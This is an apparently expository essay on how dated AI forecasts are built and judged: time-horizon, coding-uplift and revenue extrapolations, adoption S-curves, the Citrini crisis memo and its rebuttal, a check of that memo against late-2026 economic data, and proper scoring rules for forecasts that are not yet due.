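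With 10% shrinkage, the waits are 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1). An AI on this curve could therefore do tasks of any length by the time an AI on the straight line could do a year's work.

The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve, 45% to a constant doubling time and 10% to a slowdown. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The authors chose 10% because, as Lifland recalls, it seemed "roughly reasonable".

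The blogger titotal criticized this choice in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), arguing that the curve had little justification in theory or data and that a forecaster could fit very different curves to the same few points. Titotal also pointed out that the curve makes the starting point nearly irrelevant. By the table's arithmetic, an AI that starts with a horizon of two minutes instead of two hours reaches a working year after 32 months instead of 26, and its horizon becomes infinite in the same month either way. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the author's choice of curve.

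Another of titotal's objections concerned the speed-up from AI helping with AI research. The model assumed that this speed-up would begin before coding was fully automated, and titotal argued that the same assumption, run backwards in time, matched past progress poorly.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and they paid a $500 bounty for them. They still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that no better model existed.

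Lifland has since described one of the errors in more detail. The old model assumed that if AI made a company's software research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. But research has diminishing returns. The same effort achieves less once a team has found the easy improvements, so some of the extra productivity only keeps progress at its old rate. If algorithms were already close to their limit, an AI could make researchers a million times more productive and still achieve almost nothing.

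The AI Futures Project corrected this in the model it published in December 2025, which put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model did. It attributed much of the change to smaller research speed-ups before coding is fully automated. The new model kept the superexponential curve despite titotal's objection. Lifland gives the curve 90% weight, twice as much as before, with a wide range for how quickly doubling times shrink.

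The December model also switched from calendar time to effective compute as the basis for projecting time horizons. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI model, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. This lets the forecaster allow for a slowdown in spending. Companies can't keep multiplying their chips and research staff at the present rate, so if AI hasn't automated much research within a few years, each doubling of the time horizon will take longer.

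### Coding uplift

Even with the right curve, a forecaster who uses time horizons has to decide which horizon would let a company do without its human coders, and nobody knows the answer. In AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon for an Automated Coder from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They call this a huge weakness of the method, along with the disagreement about superexponential curves.

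Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part due to AI is the uplift minus 1. The authors assume that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2x at present, an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

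All three inputs are partly guesses. The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who reported an uplift of 1.25x with one model and 4x with another about seven months later. Subtracting 1 from each figure gives a rise from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the second model was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

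The two survey figures aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one is a median among selected heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. The paper argues that a constant bias wouldn't produce such rapid growth, but this answers the concern only if enthusiasm for the newer model didn't increase the bias.

A METR study found a far lower uplift, between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought those numbers were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value.

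The date depends heavily on which evidence one believes:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Months to 20x | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 | spring 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | spring 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 | spring 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 44 | spring 2030 |

The target matters less, since using 32x instead of 20x in Kokotajlo's calculation adds less than four months. The 32x figure is the uplift in the project's full model when the Automated Coder arrives. Choosing the target level is the hardest question when extrapolating time horizons, but it is fairly unimportant in the uplift method. The uplift method does require a good estimate of today's uplift, which should be easier to get but so far hasn't been. Daniel Filan, who was working at METR when he interviewed Lifland for AXRP, said that researchers struggle to measure uplift now because few developers will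 give up AI for an experiment.

### Revenue

The August update also dates the Automated Coder by revenue. It relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The update then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder, and uses the date when the trend reaches that amount.

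If that company would earn ten times as much as today's leader (a figure chosen only for illustration), it would be a year away at tenfold annual growth. The authors expect growth to slow and use a rate of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold, the company would be about 15 months away.

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift but less closely tied to coding ability. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of a company's computing power goes to customers instead of research, and the method doesn't account for changes in either. The AI Futures Project therefore gives uplift the most weight.

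Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But the agreement is weak evidence. The same person guessed the inputs for all three methods, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views. The methods also share most of the model. Each sets how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, and then the same assumptions about computing power and research determine when such an AI arrives.

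### AI that speeds up AI research

All these extrapolations become less reliable once AI does a large part of AI research, because the capability being predicted then changes the rate of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three stages. First, more capable AI does more and better research. Second, that research adds to the total research effort, though a shortage of computing power for experiments may limit the gain. Third, more research effort produces more capable AI, subject to diminishing returns.

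In the December model, the loop accelerates without any additional chips if each software improvement raises research effort by more than it raises the research needed for the next one. The model represents these two effects with the numbers M and β, and progress accelerates if M is greater than β. If β is 2, making software ten times more efficient takes 100 times as much accumulated research (10^2). If M is 1, that improvement raises research effort only tenfold and the next improvement takes longer than the last, but if M is 3, effort rises a thousandfold and the next improvement comes sooner.

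The paper estimates β from the history of AI since the early 2010s. M is harder to estimate. For this, the paper combines answers from people at AI companies, who were asked how much better the best researchers are than typical ones at choosing experiments, with data on how quickly AI has gone from typical to top human performance in other fields. Small differences in either estimate can decide whether the model produces an explosion.

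METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided new evidence about the first stage in November 2026. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

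Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. In their August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's fast settings. They then discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace the human researchers as well as the coders, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

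This is a reasonable way to update a model, but it relies on the model's most extreme runs just after events have shown that part of the model was wrong. The authors looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gets a similarly early date from the same report. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious. He thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, since computing power could still become the bottleneck.

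### Choosing one date for a story

A forecasting model produces a range of dates, often a very wide one, but a scenario has to put the event in one month. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

*AI 2027* mostly started with the story and added the model afterwards. Lifland, one of its authors, told AXRP that the first draft dates from early 2024, when 2027 was his co-author Kokotajlo's median for AGI. METR hadn't yet published its trend. Kokotajlo thought that AI already did well at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had hardly begun to train models for those. On every benchmark he could find, the trend also had AI reaching the maximum score by the end of 2027.

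The timelines model came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a great deal of rewriting. The team kept 2027 even after Kokotajlo's median had moved later, partly because, as Alexander admitted on Astral Codex Ten, changing it "would be annoying". The separate forecast of what happens after coding is automated did affect the spacing of events within the story, but the published timelines model mainly explained the team's reasoning about the year. Both the model's results and its errors therefore matter less to the case for 2027 than they might seem to.

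A forecaster may also adjust the model's result. The old model gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland kept his estimate at 2030 because models tend to have mistakes and omissions their makers haven't noticed, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. In August 2026 he again chose a later date than the model's, but by a smaller margin because the new model has had more testing. His co-author Brendan Halstead reduced the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier.

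These adjustments follow no formula, and they can matter as much as the calculations. Adjusting towards later dates on average makes sense, because delays can be much longer than speed-ups.

A single date, like a whole scenario, becomes less likely with each assumption it depends on. Suppose a date requires that the trend continues, success on tests carries over to real work, the target is right, the companies get enough chips, and no government intervenes. If each of these has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 33% (0.8^5).

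The assumptions aren't independent, so the order of the conditions matters. Lifland notes that if companies automate coding early, it will probably be because the job took less computing power and ingenuity than expected, in which case the later steps should be easier too. Multiplying separately estimated chances would therefore make a fast scenario look less likely than it is.

Writing down the most likely event at every step creates a different problem. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for each month will leave it out of a two-year story, even though the chance of at least one such event in 24 months is 52%. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* should have included more strange events, though he recognises that critics would have seized on each one.

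Finally, a date may come with a condition. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI develops "as fast as is technically feasible", without a deliberate slowdown. To estimate what will actually happen, a reader also has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If the project gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 on this condition, and the reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the reader's own figure should be 40%. Readers can't confidently make this correction to the project's earlier forecasts. The authors concede that their supplementary materials implied the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of them were assuming there wouldn't be any.

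## How dates for adoption and economic effects are set

If Kokotajlo's central estimates are right, an Automated Coder will exist at one company in May 2028. To estimate when it will affect jobs elsewhere, a forecaster has to add a delay for adoption. That delay can easily be longer than the wait for the technology, and forecasters have no chart like METR's for estimating it.

### After the agent works

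Even if an agent can pay a company's invoices as well as a clerk can, the company still has to decide whether the agent is cheaper, counting the hours somebody spends checking it. The answer may change as other companies adopt agents. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written for the trading firm Citadel Securities, Frank Flight (2026) points out that rapid automation would push up the price of computing power. Companies would stop replacing people in any task where the computing came to cost more than the labour.

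Even if an agent is affordable, someone has to connect it to the company's accounts, give it permission to move money and budget for the project. Budgeting alone can take half a year. In Citrini's mock memo from 2028, companies set their 2026 software budgets in the last quarter of 2025, so their buyers cannot act on what the new coding agents can do until the mid-year review.

Managers also need a reason to trust the agent, and a vendor's own tests may not be enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Liability is also a problem, because someone has to bear the loss when an agent sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier.

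Reorganising the work tends to take longest. An agent that takes over half of a clerk's tasks saves little if the company keeps the clerk for the other half. To get the rest of the saving, the company has to merge jobs, drop checks it no longer needs and retrain the people who stay.

### How the speed of spread moves the date

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. Forecasters draw this as an S-curve, and the simplest version is the logistic function that METR also uses:

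share of adopters = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(*t* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the date when half of the possible users have adopted the technology and *r* sets the speed. The time from 10% to 90% adoption is 4.39/*r*. Suppose that a working agent goes on sale in January 2027 and that 1% of the employers who could use it do so immediately. The later dates then depend only on the speed:

| Time from 10% to 90% | Share after one year | 10% adoption | 50% adoption | 90% adoption |
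|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.3% | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 5 years | 2.4% | 2029 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 10 years | 1.5% | 2032 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 20 years | 1.2% | 2037 | 2047 | 2057 |

If the agent arrives a year late, every date in the table moves by one year. Changing the spread from five years to ten moves the 50% date by five years. For predicting effects on jobs, the length of the spread therefore matters more than whether the agent arrives in 2027 or 2028.

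The slower rows are hard to tell apart in the first year, and the ceiling on adoption is even harder to see. If only 60% of employers ever adopt the agent, the 50% date in the ten-year row is delayed by another two and a half years, although the early part of the curve looks almost the same.

### Decades or years?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like the bottom row. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. In their account, products spread as fast as people, organisations and laws change, and better AI doesn't necessarily speed up that change.

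Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they had redesigned their factories around the flow of production, supplied power wherever a machine needed it, and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. This took nearly 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect regulation and the consequences of mistakes to keep AI adoption slow in medicine and other areas where errors can kill.

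Early adoption figures for generative AI suggest a faster pace. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that computers were expensive while chatbot accounts are free, and that many of those adults hardly used generative AI. They cite an estimate that AI assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

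That answer works against user counts but less well against revenue, because light users don't pay much. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), drawing on a securities filing, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. This twelvefold growth is faster than the first year of even the two-year row. Growth had slowed to about 47% a quarter by then, but that rate would still multiply revenue by 4.7 over a year, which lies between the two-year and five-year rows.

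Revenue growth is only a rough guide to the adoption curve, because some of it comes from existing customers who spend more, and some may come from customers who switch from rivals. A company can also grow very fast in one trade, such as programming, while neighbouring trades barely change. Still, a forecaster who assumes that adoption will take 20 years to spread now has to explain why customers are paying so much so early. The best explanation is probably that customers buy AI before they reorganise work around it.

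Programmers are a good test of that answer because they adopted agents early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double, and the share later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence that the extra code worked, but weaker evidence that anyone needed it, because developers with an output target can split their work into smaller changes or take on less useful ones.

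According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

Both figures can be true if coding is only part of the work behind a release. If coding takes 36% of that work, and AI makes it 2.8 times faster without changing the rest, releases rise by 30% (1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3). The remaining 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%, unless somebody also sped up the other work or found a way to skip it.

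### The Citrini memo's chain of events

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is the best-known attempt to put dates on what would happen if companies adopted AI quickly. Citrini doesn't offer it as a prediction, and writes in the closing lines that some of the events certainly won't happen.

The chain of events begins in late 2025, when coding agents become good enough for a competent developer to copy the core of a business program within weeks. In the summer of 2026, one buyer gets a 30% discount from a supplier just by mentioning that it could do this. Software companies charge per user, so they lose more revenue when a client cuts 15% of its staff and cancels 15% of its licences. The software companies then cut their own staff and spend the savings on AI.

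In one scenario, shopping agents are comparing prices, renegotiating subscriptions and avoiding card fees by early 2027, which hurts every business that profited from customers' laziness. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and so many others do the same that pay for such work falls too. High earners live on their savings for two or three quarters, which delays the fall in spending, but the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

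The losses then reach lenders. Private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system, have financed buyouts of software companies on the assumption that subscribers would keep renewing. In September 2027 Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Much of the money behind such loans belongs to life insurers. Regulators make the insurers hold more capital against these loans, so the insurers have to raise money or sell assets when assets are already getting hard to sell. Share prices crash that November. By June 2028, with unemployment above 10%, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year, and the narrator worries about the country's $13 trillion of mortgages.

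The memo gives no adoption curve or growth rate for AI from which a reader could derive these dates. Their spacing mostly follows annual budgets, quarterly results and the few months that savings last. The chain of events takes 28 months from publication to the final scene in June 2028. If each step took twice as long, the final scene would fall in October 2030. Linas argues in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that the memo's scenario requires the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has, while everything that might slow the collapse fails at once.

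In the memo, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending (on holidays, restaurants and other things people can do without) by 3–4%. White-collar workers account for about 75% of this spending, so if 2% of them lost their jobs and stopped all such spending, the total would fall by only 1.5%. The rest has to come from layoffs concentrated among the best paid, or from workers who keep their jobs but save more out of fear. The memo includes both, so its figure is possible.

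### Reception and rebuttal

James van Geelen, the founder of Citrini, had been warning about white-collar jobs since at least April 2025, according to Fortune (2026), but the memo reached a much larger audience. Linas reports that 16 million people read it on X, and that IBM's shares fell by nearly 13% and those of KKR, a large private-credit manager, by 9%. Nobody can say how much of those falls the memo caused, but investors clearly took it seriously enough for Citadel Securities to publish Flight's rebuttal two days later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, was impressed by the rebuttal.

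The rebuttal pointed out that in February 2026 unemployment was 4.28%, advertised jobs for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and surveys showed no jump in daily use of AI at work. It also argued that AI could improve itself without the economy adopting it at the same rate. Flight expects adoption to follow an S-curve, slowing as integration gets expensive, regulation arrives and the remaining uses become less profitable.

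Flight also makes an accounting objection. Everything an economy produces counts as somebody's purchase or investment, so measured output can't keep rising while total demand collapses. In the memo, output does fall in 2027 and spending on data centres holds up before that, so the objection doesn't quite refute it, but where the money goes still needs explaining.

In the memo's example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Employees have lost $30 million, AI suppliers have gained $15 million, and the company has $15 million left over. For total demand to fall much, the suppliers and the company's shareholders must spend far less of that $30 million than the employees would have, and lower prices, new investment and government payments must fail to make up the difference. Citrini's narrator blames slow, quarrelling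 politicians for government payments falling short, while Flight expects democracies to act.

The same example bears on Flight's point about the price of computing. In it, $15 million of AI replaces $30 million of labour, so doubling AI prices would remove the saving and stop the layoffs. Elsewhere in the memo, an agent does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, one seventy-fifth of the cost, and even a tenfold price rise would hardly slow adoption. The memo describes a spiral "with no natural brake", which is believable only at the second price.

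Flight overreaches in the other direction by claiming that a lasting fall in demand would require AI to replace nearly all labour. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. A loss of perhaps one job in sixteen, if it came quickly and hit people with large mortgages, could cause a severe recession, though not necessarily a lasting one.

### The memo's record by December 2026

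Some of the memo's claims could be tested by early December 2026, but these covered only the start of the chain, not its financial part. The job figures in the table are Bureau of Labor Statistics data reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026), and Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The market figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at a Fresh Record, Up 0.6% to 7,822* (2026) and two Associated Press reports, *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026) and *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

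| Claim in the memo | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 peaks in October 2026, near 8,000 | Record high in October; 7,822.72 on 6 October, 7,297.49 on 27 November | Right so far |
| Nasdaq above 30,000 by October | Nasdaq-100 near 31,300 on 6 October; Nasdaq Composite 24,129.50 on 27 November | Depends on the index |
| A wave of AI layoffs starts in early 2026 | Layoff rate steady in October | Little sign nationally |
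| Job openings below 5.5 million in October | 7.739 million, the most since May 2024 | Wrong |
| About 1.7 unemployed people per opening | About 0.9 | Wrong |
| White-collar openings collapse | Finance and professional services led October's openings | Wrong |
| Real wages fall for most of 2026 | Hourly pay up 3% over the year, prices up 3.7% | Right |
| Unemployment rate still looks normal | 4.0% in November | Right |
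| 10-year Treasury yield falls from 4.3% in October to 3.2% four months later | 5.01% on 4 December | Wrong so far |

The 0.9 is an estimate based on a labour force of roughly 170 million. The memo's figure for job openings might refer to August, since the official survey comes out about two months late, but it would still be too low. The lowest rate of openings in Irwin's chart, which starts in 2021, is 4%, or around 6.7 million jobs.

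In the memo, output per hour also grows at rates last seen in the 1950s. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The memo also has the economy growing by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage before adjusting for inflation, which is easy to reach when prices alone are rising by 3.7%.

Other claims are about single companies and products. In October 2026, the software company ServiceNow lays off 15% of its staff and its shares fall 18%. GE Vernova has sold all its turbines until 2040. By the end of the year, agents plan holidays faster and more cheaply than any booking site. These are illustrations, and Citrini's argument would hold even if all of them were wrong.

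The October peak is the memo's most striking success. By 20 November the S&P 500 had fallen more than 10% from its high. The index could still pass that peak, since a rise of about 7% from its level on 27 November would take it above its 6 October close, and it rose 5.6% in that week alone. The reported reason for the fall is also closer to what AI sceptics would expect than to Citrini's scenario, in which AI exceeds every expectation and the economy suffers for it. In December, Associated Press described investors who doubted that AI would earn enough to justify its cost, after a report that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets.

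The fall in real wages can likewise be explained without AI, by high inflation and by fuel prices that a war with Iran pushed up. In Citrini's scenario, demand and interest rates fall, and the bond market reacts first. Investors instead expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December to control inflation.

The low unemployment rate doesn't favour either side much. Flight would have predicted it, but so did Citrini, whose narrator describes the headline rate staying low through 2026. The job market was weak. Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, and Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports average growth of only 71,000 jobs a month for the year. Rainey notes that the labour force had shrunk by a million in twelve months, which makes the unemployment rate look better. But even if all of those people were still looking for work, the rate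 would be only about 4.6%.

Claims about white-collar openings and bond yields could distinguish the two accounts in 2026, and the memo is wrong on both so far. Its next large test is its prediction of a recession by the second quarter of 2027. Even if a recession arrives on schedule, its causes would need checking, because there are ordinary reasons to expect one. Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, reports that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics already thought the boom was in its late stages.

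### Missing jobs and young workers

October's openings cover only one month and count advertised jobs, not hires. EconoTimes reports that hires fell by 104,000 that month while openings rose. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covers a longer-term study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. The study names AI as a possible cause, but attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs.

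If companies shrink by not hiring, young workers should suffer first. *AI 2027* describes turmoil among junior programmers in late 2026. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. They didn't find that AI was displacing workers in general.

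Such a gap could have causes other than AI. For instance, companies that hired too many programmers during the pandemic would later have hired fewer young ones even without AI. Studies from other countries help a little in separating these causes. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but did not detect a fall in total employment in those occupations. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations that AI hardly affects, which suggests a broader cause.

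The crisis in Citrini's memo depends on well-paid, mid-career professionals, who buy the houses and do most of the discretionary spending. Even if AI explains the whole American gap, it is affecting a different group. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job as a programmer has a real problem, but probably has no mortgage to default on.

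## How a dated prediction is scored

The simplest way to grade a dated prediction is to wait for its deadline and record a hit or a miss. The annual State of AI Report (2026) does this with its own predictions, which have deadlines about a year away. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 23 as misses and 13 as partials, such as a prediction that named the right trend but the wrong company. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

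Hit-or-miss grading treats a milestone that arrives one month or three years late the same as one that never arrives. In 2018, for example, the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They recorded a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They defend the strict deadline on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", although they say that most of their misses were about timing.

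A prediction needs a deadline to be testable, but grading it only as a hit or a miss treats agents that arrive a month late the same as agents that never arrive. It also ignores how hard the prediction was. Someone who predicts every January that nothing unusual will happen that year will score well without giving readers any useful information.

More labels help a little. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) sorts 53 of that scenario's predictions into six groups, including "Behind" and "Not Yet Testable". It counts 27 of them, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% if the nine predictions that are not yet testable are left out, and falls to 26% of all 53 if only confirmed predictions count. Another 13 are "Emerging", which could turn out either way.

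### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives a probability can get partial credit. Suppose A gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and B gives it 5%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As defined here, lower is better for both scores.

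| Forecaster | Brier, no arrival | Brier, arrival | Logarithmic, no arrival | Logarithmic, arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| B (5%) | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. If the milestone arrives, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance has a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 0.1% has 0.998, which is almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of 0% would receive an infinite penalty.

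Both scores are *proper*, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If A believes the probability is 30% and reports that, A's expected Brier score is 0.21. Reporting 0% raises it to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. The absolute difference between probability and outcome isn't a proper score. A's expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%, so A would have an incentive to exaggerate.

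### Scoring a spread of dates

Most forecasters of working agents have a spread of dates in mind. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) extends the idea of a proper score to such spreads. One way to build a score is to treat the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each year, about whether the milestone has arrived by then. Suppose A and B give these answers:

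| Chance of arrival by the end of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 55% | 70% | 80% | 87% |
| B | 5% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Each answer gets a Brier score, and the forecaster's total is the sum of all five:

| Milestone arrives in | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.44 | 2.27 |
| 2028 | 0.54 | 1.51 |
| 2029 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 2030 | 1.54 | 0.51 |
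| after 2030 | 2.28 | 0.31 |

A's median falls in 2027. A's penalty is only slightly larger for an arrival in 2028 than for one in 2027, and it then grows with each year of delay. Hit-or-miss grading loses these differences. Statisticians usually apply the same idea at every moment instead of at each year's end, and call the result the continuous ranked probability score.

When applied to dates, the logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual year, so it gives no credit for being close. If the milestone arrives in 2028 and two people had each given that year 1%, they get the same penalty, even if one had put most of the remaining probability on 2027 and the other had put it on 2070.

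The forecasting site Metaculus uses a version of the logarithmic score. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the site scores a forecast for a continuous quantity by the height of its probability curve at the true value, and limits how sharp the curve can be because the score would otherwise have no maximum. If the true value lies outside the question's range, the site scores the forecast as a yes-or-no prediction of that outcome. For a question that stopped at the end of 2030, A would have put 13% beyond the range and B 60%. If the milestone hadn't arrived by then, A's logarithmic penalty would be 2.04 and B's would be 0.51.

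### Predictions that are not yet due

In December 2026 nobody can fully score forecasts like A's and B's, because a milestone that hasn't arrived could still arrive in any later year. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and it is common in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive.

Scoring only the milestones that have arrived favours people who predict early dates. If an author predicts that ten milestones will arrive by 2026 and six do, grading only those six gives the author a perfect record. But counting every milestone that hasn't arrived as a failure would penalise someone today for a prediction dated 2030.

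*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) proposes reducing the forecast to the same level of detail as the data before scoring it. At the end of 2026, this combines all later dates into a single outcome, "not yet", to which A gave 70% and B gave 95%. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, A's Brier score is 0.09 and B's is 0.0025, as in the first table.

B did better, but how much should this change anyone's mind about the two forecasters? By Bayes' rule, the odds that B has the better picture of AI rise by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to what happened:

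0.95 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.36

A reader who began with even odds should now be about 58% confident that B is right. If the milestone had arrived, the ratio would have been 0.30 ÷ 0.05, or 6 to 1 in A's favour, and the same reader would be 86% confident in A. One year without the milestone is therefore much weaker evidence for B, the sceptic, than an early arrival would have been for A, the optimist.

The evidence for B builds slowly as years pass without the milestone. The ratio reaches 1.96 at the end of 2027, 2.7 a year later and 4.6 by the end of 2030. When a forecaster's median date passes without the milestone, the ratio against that forecaster can't be higher than 2, because the forecaster gave this outcome 50% and nobody could have given it more than 100%. The limit is lower for someone whose median is later. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June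 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, the ratio favoring a rival who had called that impossible is only 1 ÷ 0.90, or 1.11 to 1.

Several questions together can provide more evidence than one. If A and B had disagreed in the same way about ten unrelated milestones and none had arrived, the odds would have shifted by a factor of 1.36 to the tenth power, or about 21. But AI milestones are related. One disappointing year for language models would delay most of them at once, so ten misses may provide little more evidence than one.

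Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check calibration, which is whether things a forecaster calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Even ten unrelated questions would be too few, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 30% ten times will see between one and five of those events happen about 92% of the time.

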